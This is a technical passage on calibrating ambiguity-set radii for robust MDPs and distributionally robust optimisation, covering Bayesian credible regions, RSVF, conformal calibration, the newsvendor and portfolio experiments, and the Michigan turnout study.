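A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it with the log. The resulting posterior shows which transition probabilities remain plausible. Russel and Petrik draw 1,000 sets of probabilities from it, centre each ambiguity set at the average draw, and choose the smallest L1 radius that excludes less than a fraction δ/(S·A) of the draws. They call this set a *Bayesian credible region*. In the three-state example, a prior that treats all distributions as equally likely gives a radius of about 0.6 instead of 1.05.

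The 90% in the guarantee is now a probability over models given this log, and it is only as reliable as the prior. The guarantee still covers only the logged environment, because the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, as the chi-square and Wasserstein sampling radii do.

Even this set is larger than a cost bound needs. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible next states. The first two have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1, and their posterior mean probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. (These papers maximise reward, so their certificates are lower bounds.) At 80% confidence the credible region has a radius of 0.277. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the split between the first two states, which doesn't affect the expected reward because both have the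 same reward. The adversary uses the whole radius to raise the probability of the third state to 0.18, and the certified reward is 0.025. The paper reports that 80% of plausible models reach a reward of 0.17. An exact calculation from its posterior gives 0.15, which is six times the certified reward.

Russel and Petrik's algorithm RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions", fits the sets to the rewards that matter. A *value function* lists the expected future reward from each state, and RSVF builds up a collection of candidates:

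1. For each candidate and each pair, it finds a level that the expected value of the next state reaches in all but a share δ/(S·A) of the posterior draws.
2. It then finds the smallest L1 ball that, for every candidate so far, includes at least one distribution at or below that level. The centre of the ball is free to move.
3. It solves the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function.
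4. If the balls also pass the test in step 2 for the new value function, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new function to the collection and repeats, switching to credible regions after 100 rounds.

With only one candidate, the smallest ball has a radius of zero, because a single well-placed distribution passes the test. An RSVF radius therefore does not measure how far the true distribution may lie from the centre. Once the log is given, the final value function is a fixed list of numbers, and the bound holds because the posterior needs to cover only that list. Russel and Petrik say the method does not provide a frequentist guarantee, one that holds over repeated samples from a fixed environment. In that setting, the value function varies with the sample.

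*Beyond Confidence Regions* tests the bounds on simulated data from known models. The simplest test has one transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, and uses 200 simulated logs at each sample size. At 95% confidence, a bound with no slack should fail 5% of the time. A longer version of the paper reports that RSVF failed at that rate, while the credible regions and the Hoeffding sets never failed.

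RSVF was too cautious in full MDPs. No robust method's bound failed in 100 repetitions on either RiverSwim, a benchmark in which a swimmer swims against a current, or a model of an invasive species that a land manager can treat. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found that RSVF's bounds for the species model were tighter than the credible-region bounds by almost a factor of two, again with no failures. They attribute the remaining slack to the division of δ among all the pairs, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

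### Percentiles without a radius

RSVF bounds the *percentile criterion*, the reward that a policy achieves under, say, 95% of plausible models. Maximising it exactly is NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues compute a lower bound without constructing any ambiguity set. For each state and action, they calculate the expected value of the next step under every posterior draw and take a low quantile of the results. They then choose the action with the highest quantile and repeat until the values settle. Using the quantile δ/S in each state gives confidence 1 − δ overall.

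This method is equivalent to a robust MDP whose sets depend on the value function. With plentiful data, Lobo and colleagues show that a credible region must be larger than these sets in at least one direction, by a factor of

√(chi-square quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom) / (normal quantile).

At 95% confidence, the factor is 1.5 for three states and 6.7 for 100. The cause is the same as for the KL ball over 100 categories, whose radius had to cover errors that don't affect the violation rate.

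They also compared the policies that the methods produce, scoring each by the reward it reaches in 95% of held-out posterior models.

| Problem | Quantile method | Credible region (L1) | Hoeffding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 5 states | 68.5 | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| Inventory, 30 states | 458 | 370 | 0 |
| Pest control, 50 states, small posterior sample | −3,102 | −5,615 | −8,648 |
| Pest control, 50 states | −4,577 | −6,013 | −9,127 |

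With five states, the quantile method and the credible region score almost the same, while the Hoeffding set scores about a quarter lower. With 30 or 50 states, all three scores are far apart. On the inventory problem, a credible region with optimised weights scored 454, so the shape of the set accounts for much of the gap there. The held-out models come from the same posterior as the training models, so the scores measure protection against limited data, not against a change in the environment.

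*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods give only bounds. It considers summaries of an uncertain return that depend only on the return's distribution and never fall when the return rises. Among these, it finds that a step-by-step calculation can optimise only the worst case, the best case and the average, which excludes percentiles. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) therefore also takes quantiles one step at a time, and proves that the result is a lower bound on the percentile.

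Benyamine and colleagues also distinguish an environment drawn once from one redrawn at every step. In their example, a system stays in its starting state with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1. If it incurs a cost of 1 per step until it leaves, the expected total at γ = 0.99 is about 4.7 when the probability is drawn once and 2.0 when it is redrawn at each step, because a single high draw then no longer persists. Estimation error corresponds to a single draw, since the logged environment has one true set of probabilities, while day-to-day variation is closer to redrawing at each step.

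Other methods replace the radius with a list of possible environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) forms its set from mixtures of several transition models, such as one for each pattern of customer demand, so the set is large only if the models differ. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with several prototypes of how a threat might behave and drops those that observations make implausible. Both methods require someone to write the list, and the policy's cost may exceed the certified bound in an environment outside it.

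### How a small radius compounds

Suppose a policy incurs no cost in any logged state, and the model includes one further state that the log never visits. Once the system enters that state it stays there, incurring a cost of 1 per step and therefore 100 in total. With an L1 radius of 0.02, the adversary can send 1% of the probability there at every step. The worst-case cost from an ordinary state satisfies

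v = 0.99 × (0.99·v + 0.01 × 100),

which gives v = 0.99/0.0199, or about 49.7. The policy has a nominal cost of zero, and the analyst can certify only about half of the maximum possible cost.

In one step, moving 1% of the probability raises a cost between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. But a discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next hundred steps, and a 1% chance per step of entering the bad state adds up to a 63% chance over those steps. Certifying a cost of 10 would require an L1 radius of about 0.0022, which takes about 2.2 million visits to the pair by the three-state formula.

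A KL ball excludes the move because the move's nominal probability is zero, so the certified cost is zero at every radius. Russel and Petrik get a similar effect in their experiments by modifying the Hoeffding sets to exclude any transition missing from the data. This makes the sets less conservative, and in this example it would lower the certified cost from 49.7 to zero.

The result depends strongly on whether the nominal probability is exactly zero. If it is 0.01% instead, the nominal cost is about 1. A KL radius of 0.01 nats at each step lets the adversary raise the probability to 0.38%, and the certified cost is about 27.

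Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, identify the radius beyond which increasing the KL budget per step has no effect. If the smallest nonzero transition probability is p, this radius is log(1/p) nats, or 9.2 nats for p = 0.0001. At this radius the adversary can make any possible transition certain, so the certificate gives the cost of the worst path that the nominal model allows.

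### Budgets per step and per trajectory

Wang, Bastian and colleagues allow a fixed divergence at every transition. The KL radii in the running example, like those of Blanchet and Kallus and their colleagues, apply to a whole episode. For an episode of many steps, the chain rule for KL divergence connects the two. If P and Q describe whole trajectories with the same starting distribution and the same policy, then

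KL(Q, P) = Σ over steps t of E_Q[KL divergence of the transition at step t].

If no transition diverges by more than 0.01 nats, a trajectory of 20 steps diverges by at most 0.2 nats. In the running example, a radius of 0.2 nats allows the violation rate to rise from 5% to 23.6%. Someone who mistakenly used 0.01 as the radius for the whole trajectory would certify a rate of 8.4% and pass the policy.

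How much of the 0.2 nats the adversary can use depends on how the risk is spread across steps. If all the risk comes in one step, and earlier steps do not affect it, only that step's 0.01 nats matters and the worst-case violation rate is 8.4%. If the 5% is spread evenly over 20 steps, each step has a violation probability of 0.26%, which the adversary can raise to 1.25%, or 22.3% over the episode. An analyst who doesn't know how the risk is spread can use the chain rule in reverse and allow 0.0207/20, or about 0.001 nats per step, which keeps the worst case within the 10% budget.

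A trajectory radius of 0.2 nats is not equivalent to a radius of 0.01 at each of 20 steps, because the adversary may put the whole 0.2 into one step. The expectation in the chain rule also weights each state by how often it is visited under Q. The transition distribution at a state visited in 1% of episodes could therefore diverge by 20 nats and add only 0.2 to the trajectory divergence. So a certificate with a fixed radius per step does not, in general, cover every distribution in the trajectory ball, even if the per-step radius is 0.2.

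When the number of steps is not fixed, the total divergence allowed depends on the discount factor. A factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step, so episodes last 100 steps on average. A radius of 0.01 nats per step therefore allows up to 1 nat per episode, which is enough to raise a 5% violation rate to about 55%.

Radii are harder to compare when they also use different distances, because the conversion depends on the probabilities. With the 5% risk spread evenly over 20 steps, an L1 radius of 0.02 per step gives a worst-case risk of 22.3%, almost exactly the same as 0.01 nats per step. But for a transition with two equally likely outcomes, the L1 radius allows a move from 50% to 51%, while 0.01 nats allows a move to 57%. A radius of 0.01 may therefore allow very different changes in two papers, and a reader can compare them only after converting both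 radii to the same distance over the same number of steps.

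## Calibrating the radius on simulated environments

With a simulator, an analyst can create many environments, for example by varying weather, traffic and road layout, and measure how far each one lies from the nominal distribution, which isn't possible with a log from only one environment. The analyst can then use a high quantile of those distances as the radius. *Split-conformal calibration* picks the quantile so that the guarantee holds with a finite number of environments, whatever the distribution of the distances.

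### The rank rule

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* applies the method to Wasserstein balls, though the argument works for any distance. A model f first predicts the distance from features the analyst can observe, such as sample size or volatility. Calibration then corrects the model's errors:

1. Fit f on one group of environments and set aside T others for calibration.
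2. In each calibration environment, measure the true distance R and compute the residual S = R − f.
3. Sort the T residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉ and β is the permitted probability of failure.
4. For a new environment, add this residual to the model's prediction. The sum is the radius, or zero if the sum is negative.

If f is zero everywhere, the radius is simply the k-th smallest distance.

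The guarantee requires *exchangeable environments*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, so a new one is no more likely to be extreme than those already seen. Independent draws from one simulator meet this condition. When the new environment's residual is ranked together with the T calibration residuals, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to T + 1. The new residual is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration residual exactly when its rank is at most k, which happens with probability k/(T + 1). This probability is at least 1 − β by the choice of k, and ties can only raise it. Whenever the new residual is within this bound, the new distribution lies inside the ball and the certificate holds.

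If k is T + 1, there is no kth smallest residual and the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore needs (T + 1)(1 − β) ≤ T, or T ≥ 1/β − 1, which means at least 19 environments for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. With 19 environments at 95% coverage, the radius is the largest residual, so a KL radius is infinite if even one simulated environment has an outcome missing from the logs. With 39, the radius is the second-largest residual, which stays finite if only one environment has such an outcome.

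The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and new environments, so an unlucky calibration set can give a radius that is too small. If the 19 environments are independent draws, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power 19) that the largest distance among them covers fewer than 90% of future environments. An analyst who wants 95% confidence that the largest distance covers at least 95% of future environments needs 59 calibration environments.

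In the running example, suppose the analyst simulates 19 cities and the largest KL distance from the nominal distribution is 0.070 nats. With this radius, the certified violation rate is 15%, so the policy fails. Because the distances are measured from the nominal distribution, they already include the sampling error in the logs, and the analyst doesn't have to combine two KL radii.

If the policy can run in the simulator, the same rank argument works on the violation rates directly. If the highest rate in the 19 cities is 8%, then 8% is a valid 95% bound for a twentieth city, and the policy passes without an ambiguity set. A radius, by contrast, has to cover a city's full distance from the logged distribution, which can include differences that have little to do with violations. But the direct bound fails for a policy that the analyst picked because it did well in those same 19 cities, whereas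 an ambiguity set that contains the new city's distribution gives a valid bound for every policy at once.

Both bounds apply to the next environment the simulator would generate, and they extend to a real deployment only if it is exchangeable with the simulated ones. They also require known distances. In simulation, the analyst can obtain these because each distribution is known or can be sampled, but at a real site the analyst must estimate them. If the estimate for a new environment falls below its true distance with probability at most γ, coverage is still at least 1 − β − γ, which is 90% when β and γ are both 5%.

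### Containment and cost in simulated tasks

The largest test of the method in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* uses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. The test covers five families of demand distribution and five sample sizes from 20 to 500, with 1,000 tasks for each combination, or 25,000 in all. In each task, a method forms a nominal distribution from a sample and draws a Wasserstein ball around it. The ball is meant to contain the distribution that produced the sample, so these are sampling radii, calibrated by simulation instead of a theorem.

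In a second test, each task is to build a portfolio of five assets from 25 observations of their returns. The 4,000 tasks are drawn from four families of return distributions. The cost is the expected loss plus the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. In both tests, regret is the true expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best possible decision. The containment target is 95%.

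| Test and method | Containment | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor: logged sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.678 |
| Newsvendor: fitted model, learned radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.222 |
| Newsvendor: fitted model, conformal radius | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.222 |
| Newsvendor: fitted model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.222 |
| Portfolio: logged sample, bootstrap radius | 0.0% | 0.029 | 0.00329 |
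| Portfolio: fitted model, learned radius | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.00329 |
| Portfolio: fitted model, conformal radius | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.00329 |
| Portfolio: fitted model, fixed radius | 100.0% | 1.119 | 0.00329 |

After conformal calibration, containment met the target in both tests. In the newsvendor problem, the learned radius was already large enough, so calibration changed almost nothing. In the portfolio problem, calibration raised containment by 14 percentage points while increasing the radius by only 6%.

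The conformal method had 80% higher regret than the bootstrap method in the newsvendor problem because it centres the ball on a fitted model instead of the logged sample. Its larger radius has no effect on regret. Whatever the order size, the cost never rises by more than 4 per unit change in demand, so a radius of r adds exactly 4r to the worst-case cost of every order. The best order is therefore the same at every radius, which is why three different radii around the fitted model have identical regret. The radius does raise the certified cost, on average by about 26 with the bootstrap, 40 with conformal calibration and 106 with the fixed radius.

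Conformal containment was 95.5% overall but ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across the 25 combinations of demand family and sample size. Several combinations with small samples and contaminated demand were clearly below 95%. This is consistent with the rank argument, which guarantees containment only on average over the whole mixture of tasks. An analyst who knows that the deployment resembles one of the groups with low containment should not rely on that average.

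In the portfolio test, the bootstrap ball never contained the true distribution, yet all 4,000 of its certificates held. Every certificate from the other three methods also held. The bootstrap radius was about a fifth of the conformal radius but still larger than necessary for the certificates to hold. Regret differed between these two methods by about one millionth, too small to distinguish from zero.

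Bootstrap certificates did worse on real returns. In a backtest of 216 monthly portfolio choices from 2007 to 2025, they held in 80.6% of months for a set of 49 US industries and 91.7% for a set of ten exchange-traded funds. By the backtest's measure of containment, the ball again did not contain the target in any month. The backtest's 12 calibration periods were also fewer than the minimum number of environments the conformal rule needs. The rule required the thirteenth smallest of 12 residuals, so the radius was infinite.

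Several of these containment figures depend on numerical approximations. In the newsvendor test, the distances come from a grid of quantiles, and the paper does not bound the grid's error. The portfolio figures use a faster substitute for the Wasserstein distance, the Sinkhorn discrepancy, computed from 64 points. Only 52% of the tasks used to train and calibrate the radius met the convergence criterion for both the fitted model and the logged sample. Ten of the 12 cases checked against an exact calculation converged, with an average relative error of 25%. Because a 6% change in the radius moves containment by 14 points, an error that large makes the 95.3% figure weak evidence of true Wasserstein containment. The certificate results do not depend on this substitute, because simulation can estimate a portfolio's true cost directly.

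Replacing a fitted distribution with a finite list of scenarios adds another error. In the newsvendor problem, with the radius held fixed, containment was 87.5% when the list was as long as the sample and 94.2% when it was ten times as long. A radius calibrated for the continuous model is too small for the shorter list.

### Unseen conditions

A third test in the same paper changes the conditions between calibration and use. It compares a ball around the logged sample with a ball around the output of a neural network that predicts the return distribution from observed features. Both balls have conformal radii with a 95% target. The test uses 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions: features within the training range, features below it, features above it, and a deliberately misspecified prediction problem.

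| Condition | Logged sample | Neural network | Neural network with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Features below the training range | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Features above the training range | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Misspecified model | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| All tasks | 88.8% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

Calibration worked when the new tasks resembled the old ones. With the logged sample at the centre, misspecification accounts for the whole shortfall from 95%. With the neural network, it accounts for about three quarters, and the rest comes mostly from features above the training range. A safety margin corrected the errors from unfamiliar features but left containment at 33% under misspecification. The neural network also had higher regret, 0.00237 against 0.00216. These figures also use the Sinkhorn substitute, but numerical error is unlikely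 to explain a fall from 94.7% to 19.4%.

A radius can also adapt after the distribution shifts. On one simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt shift, the ambiguity set with a fixed conformal radius contained the target distribution at 59.3% of steps, and its coverage never recovered. An adaptive rule, which enlarges the radius after misses and reduces it after successes, reached 94.9% and recovered 123 steps after the shift. A rule that gives recent observations more weight reached 94.7% and took 292 steps to recover. For a safety certificate, this recovery comes late, because the policy has already run under the new conditions with too small a radius. Both rules also need regular evidence about whether the last radius was large enough.

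### Calibrating on outcomes

Three other methods from 2026 use pairs of observed conditions and outcomes instead of a set of environments with known distributions. These pairs are much easier to collect, but the methods' guarantees are weaker or cover a narrower range of changes.

In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) start with a model that predicts the distribution of a single bounded number, such as the duration of a power cut. They also need held-out pairs of inputs and outcomes from the conditions in which they will use the model. For each pair, they find the outcome's percentile in the predicted distribution. If the model is right, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a quarter of the outcomes fall above the 90th percentile, the model understates how often long power cuts occur.

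A second model learns how these percentiles depend on the observed conditions. The method then moves the centre of the ball to correct the errors. It also rescales the distance between outcomes, so that the ball extends further where the original model understated the spread. For 95% confidence the radius is

r = Δ · [e + √(log(80)/(2m))],

where Δ is the range of possible outcomes, e is a 97.5%-confidence bound on the error of the percentile model, and m is the number of random scenarios standing in for the predicted distribution. With outcomes from 0 to 48 hours and 1,000 scenarios, the second term alone adds about 2.2 hours. Evenly spaced quantiles in place of random scenarios would reduce it to less than two minutes.

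The error bound e is harder to obtain. Zhou and colleagues derive one for a simple local estimator, but it requires a known limit on how fast the outcome distribution changes with the conditions. With five features, halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. For other estimators, they propose a bootstrap. They refit the percentile model on resampled data, take a high quantile of the largest changes, and add an allowance for smoothing. They describe the result as a practical proxy because it is not guaranteed to bound the true error.

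In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius on validation data to reach 90% empirical coverage, rather than using either of the earlier radii. They note that covering realised or average losses is a different event from the ambiguity set containing the distribution. They simulated four kinds of model error, 100 times each. When the only error was a shift in the mean, retraining the original model eventually became competitive with the new method. Retraining could not correct errors in the variance or tails that the model's formula could not express, and the new method had lower regret in those cases.

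They also tested the method on substation records from Indianapolis for 2014 to 2024, with a base model fitted to the first three years. From 2017 on, its regret was lower and more stable than that of an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the original model, which became more and more conservative. This also held for the longest power cuts. The comparison shows the benefit of correcting the centre and shape of the ball, but gives little evidence about whether the radius is right. The radius does not cover unobserved conditions, because the method learns the correction from outcomes in the target population. As those outcomes accumulate, the radius shrinks to zero like any other sampling radius.

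*Conformal-DRO* (2026) also starts from outcomes. It builds nested regions, each extending to less typical outcomes than the one before, and limits how much probability a distribution may place in the outer ones. The resulting set covers the distribution of a future case, which is itself random, without fully identifying that distribution.

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to set a new Wasserstein radius each day from recent returns and volatility. A separate forecasting model produces seven scenarios for each day. The data are daily returns of 20 large US stocks from January 2018 to June 2026, with the last 515 days kept for testing. Training penalises the radius nine times as heavily for each unit below the forecast error as for each unit above it. The 90th percentile of the error minimises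 this penalty, so the radius should cover the error on 90% of days.

On the test days it covered 75.5%. Guo attributes the shortfall to other parts of the training that favour good portfolios and small radii. The paper's ablations give this little support, because coverage was 75.3% without the penalty on large radii and 75.0% without the training on portfolio performance. A change in the market between the training and test periods is at least as plausible. Guo recommends a conformal correction where coverage must be strict, but the correction would not restore an exact guarantee because daily returns are not exchangeable.

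The 90% target also applies to the error on a single day, not to the distance between two distributions. A single return usually differs from the forecast mean even when the forecast distribution is exactly right, so this radius does not shrink to zero as the model improves.

The learned radius missed its coverage target by more than 14 points but was still good enough for choosing portfolios. It averaged 24.3, against 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data, and the resulting portfolios had nearly the same Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk (1.30 with the learned radius and 1.34 with the fixed one). When Guo removed the calibration penalty, the radius fell to 1.0, which was far too small. Coverage dropped to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

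### Training at one radius and testing at another

If the radius has little effect on which policy is best, an analyst can choose a good policy without knowing the right radius. Blanchet and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem with three actions. Each episode has five observed features, only two of which affect the average rewards. The reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three actions. They trained one policy with a KL radius of 0.2 and another with no robustness, each on 2,500 episodes. They computed the worst-case reward of both policies at six test radii and repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times. The certificate is a lower bound because the experiment measures reward rather than cost.

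They also drew 100 test sets, shifted each in a random direction by the full KL radius, and recorded the lowest average reward among them.

| Test radius (nats) | Worst case, no robustness | Worst case, trained at 0.2 | Lowest of 100 random shifts, trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| 0.06 | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.256 |
| 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.253 |
| 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.246 |
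| 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.240 |
| 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.233 |

The policy trained at 0.2 did better than the non-robust one at every test radius, including 0.02, a tenth of its training radius. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to the training radius. Their test does not include a policy trained at each test radius, so it does not measure the exact loss from a mismatch. But even the non-robust policy did at most 0.005 worse, so a policy trained at the wrong radius probably loses very little. The certificate for the same policy falls from 0.216 to 0.065 over the range of test radii, a change more than 30 times as large.

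The worst-case reward in a KL ball of small radius r is roughly the mean minus √(2r) standard deviations, so a larger radius lowers the certificate of every policy whose reward varies. It changes the ranking of two policies only when the one with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, as when the robust policy moves towards the least noisy action.

The last column shows that shifts of the same distance can reduce the reward by very different amounts. At 0.40 nats, the worst distribution reduces the average reward to 0.065, but the worst of 100 random shifts reduces it only to 0.233. Most changes to the environment have little effect on this policy's reward. Random shifts do not model real change, however, and bad weather may well make the low-reward outcomes more likely.

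The training radius matters more in a game that Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) study in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*. Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. Risky actions can earn more but may lead the whole group into a trap. If all four take the risk, the probability of the trap is 0.6 in training and 1 under a shift of 0.4. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents at total variation radii from 0 to 0.5 and then tested them with and without this shift.

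Agents trained with no robustness earned an average return of 0.037 under the shift. A radius of 0.1 raised this to 0.214, and a radius of 0.2 raised it to 0.254. From 0.2 to 0.5 the average stayed between 0.254 and 0.262. Without the shift, every positive radius lowered the average return slightly, from 0.366 with no robustness to between 0.334 and 0.349. The experiment used three random seeds, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.14 under the shift at the larger radii. Ghosh and colleagues therefore warn against ranking radii above 0.2.

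The exact radius mattered little above a threshold. This makes sense in a game with two actions, because a small radius already makes the risky action unattractive to most agents, and once they have switched, increasing the radius changes little. But the experimenters could find the threshold only because they knew the shift and could test under it.

Across these experiments, the radius affects the certificate more than the choice of policy, unless it is close to zero. In the newsvendor problem, it does not affect the decision. In the synthetic portfolios, radii that differed by a factor of 38 produced nearly equal regret, although the centres of the balls also differed. Good performance after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a radius is large enough to certify a cost. In the running example, raising the radius from 0.070 to 0.140 nats leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but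 raises the certified violation rate from 15% to 20%.

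## Measuring how far real sites differ

Records from several real sites contain variation that nobody planned, whereas a simulator produces only the kinds of variation its designers built in. An analyst who has such records can measure how far apart the sites' distributions are and use those distances to guide the choice of a shift radius. The evidence is strongest when outcomes are available from many similar sites, but often the analyst has only the new site's features, or only the original log.

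### The Michigan voting study

Blanchet and colleagues apply the whole procedure to a field experiment on turnout in Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The data cover 180,002 voters, each from a different household, in 101 cities. The experimenters randomly assigned five in nine households to receive nothing and one in nine to receive each of four letters. One letter appealed to civic duty, and another said that researchers would observe whether the recipients voted. The "self history" letter listed the household's past turnout. The "neighbours" letter also listed the turnout of people nearby, and said that those neighbours would learn who had voted this time.

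A policy uses a voter's year of birth, sex, household size and record in six earlier elections to choose which letter to send, if any. Its reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 otherwise, minus a social cost that rises from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the neighbours letter. Without the social cost, the neighbours letter would probably be best for everyone. Each social cost is close to the average turnout under that action, so a policy that treats everyone alike has an average reward of about zero, and a policy can do better only by matching letters to voters.

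To estimate the radius, Blanchet and colleagues took 100 of the cities, drew 20 at random, pooled their voters, and measured the KL divergence of this pool from the pool of the other 80. The chain rule splits the divergence into a covariate part and a conditional part:

KL(Q, P) = KL(Q_X, P_X) + E_Q[KL(Q_{Y|X}, P_{Y|X})],

where X stands for the recorded features and Y for the outcome. For the covariate part, they sorted birth years into five groups and household sizes into four, which together with sex gives 40 demographic categories. The six past elections give up to 64 voting records. They computed one divergence for the demographics and another for the voting records, and added the two because the features are only weakly correlated. For the conditional part, they fitted a logistic regression of voting on the features in each pool. They then averaged the divergence between the two predicted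 probabilities over the voters in the 20 cities.

They repeated this for 100 random splits, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2 nats.

They also tested policies on cities left out of training. For each of the 101 cities, they trained small decision trees on the other 100 and estimated each tree's value in the remaining city by reweighting. One tree used no robustness, and the others used radii from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows how the values varied across the cities.

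| Training radius (nats) | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robustness) | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

Robust training improved results in the worst cities, while the average over all cities stayed about the same. The improvement stopped at a radius of 0.3. At 0.4 the example tree sends almost nobody a letter, because its exceptions depend on being born before about 1917 or living in a household of six or more, and hardly any voters in the data meet either condition.

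Part of the improvement may come from the way the study scores policies. Reweighting counts a voter who received no letter 1.8 times and a voter who received a letter nine times. In a city of average size, with about 1,800 voters, the sampling error of a policy's value has a standard deviation of about 0.015 if the policy mails nobody and 0.034 if it sends everyone the neighbours letter. Both errors are larger in small cities. A policy that mails fewer people therefore has less noisy scores, which raises their 5th percentile even if the policy does no better in any city.

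### Does 0.2 measure the distance to a new city?

The policy will be used in one new city, but the estimate compares a pool of 20 cities with a pool of 80. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the average divergence of its parts. For example, pooling a city with unusually old voters and one with unusually young voters partly cancels their differences. If cities are equally large and differ slightly and independently, the divergence between the two pools averages about a sixteenth of the divergence between a single city and the rest.

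In the running example, suppose single cities lie 0.070 nats from the others on average. The pooled estimates would then average about 0.0043 nats. A radius of 0.0043 certifies a violation rate of 7.2%, so the policy passes, but the rate could reach 15% in a single city at the average distance. In Michigan, pooling probably shrinks the distance by a factor of less than sixteen, because the cities differ in size and a few large ones may dominate each pool.

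Sorting voters into groups also lowers the estimate, because grouping can never raise a KL divergence and it removes differences within each group, such as small differences in age. Blanchet and colleagues needed the groups because a birth year that occurs in the 20 cities but not in the other 80 would make the divergence infinite. Their 0.2 is therefore the divergence between the grouped distributions.

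The logistic regressions may not capture another difference. In the appendix's formula, they predict voting from a voter's features alone, without the letter the voter received. If the neighbours letter backfired in some city, a policy that relies on it would do badly there, but the regression would barely change because only one voter in nine received that letter.

Sampling noise pushes the estimate up. Two samples from the same distribution over k categories differ, on average, by about

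(k − 1)/2 · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) nats,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For the covariate part of the Michigan estimate, with pools of roughly 36,000 and 144,000 voters, this comes to about 0.002 nats, which is negligible next to 0.2. Measuring cities one at a time would remove the pooling bias but increase the noise. For a city of average size the noise would be about 0.03 nats, and for a town with 200 voters about 0.25.

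The 100 splits also reuse the same 100 cities. Two random groups of 20 share four cities on average, and at most five groups of 20 can be drawn without any overlap. So the 90% figure measures how the estimate varies between splits of these cities, not the probability that a new city lies within 0.2 nats.

With the same data, an analyst could get much closer to that probability by pooling 50 cities as the nominal distribution, measuring the distance of each of the other 50 from it, and taking the 49th smallest distance as the radius. By the conformal rank rule, a further city would fall within that radius with at least 95% probability if the cities are exchangeable. The guarantee would cover another Michigan city in the same election, but not a city in Ohio or the 2026 primary. It would also apply to the distance as measured, which depends on the groups used and includes noise.

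A ball of radius 0.2 may be too small to contain most single cities, yet it allows far worse outcomes than the study found. If 30% of people vote and the policy mails nobody, its value is zero, but within 0.2 nats turnout can fall to 5% and the value to −0.25. In the study, the policy trained at 0.2 scored below −0.079 in only about one city in twenty, and those scores include sampling noise. Most differences between cities have little effect on the reward. As with the simulated cities, the held-out scores are therefore better evidence about the next city than a certificate computed from the radius.

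Blanchet and colleagues describe the choice of 0.2 as "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", one that depends on attitudes to risk and beliefs about the new environment.

### A separate radius for conditional shift

An analyst can often observe the features of a new site before any outcomes. A fleet operator, for example, can record a city's roads, traffic and weather before its vehicles drive there. Covariate shift is then something to measure, while conditional shift remains unknown. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, treat the two differently for this reason:

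1. They train a classifier to distinguish logged cases from cases at the new site. Its predicted odds show how much more common each combination of features is at the new site.
2. They reweight the logged cases by these odds, so that the features match those of the new site.
3. They take the worst case over changes in the conditional distribution only, with a radius that applies to almost every combination of features.

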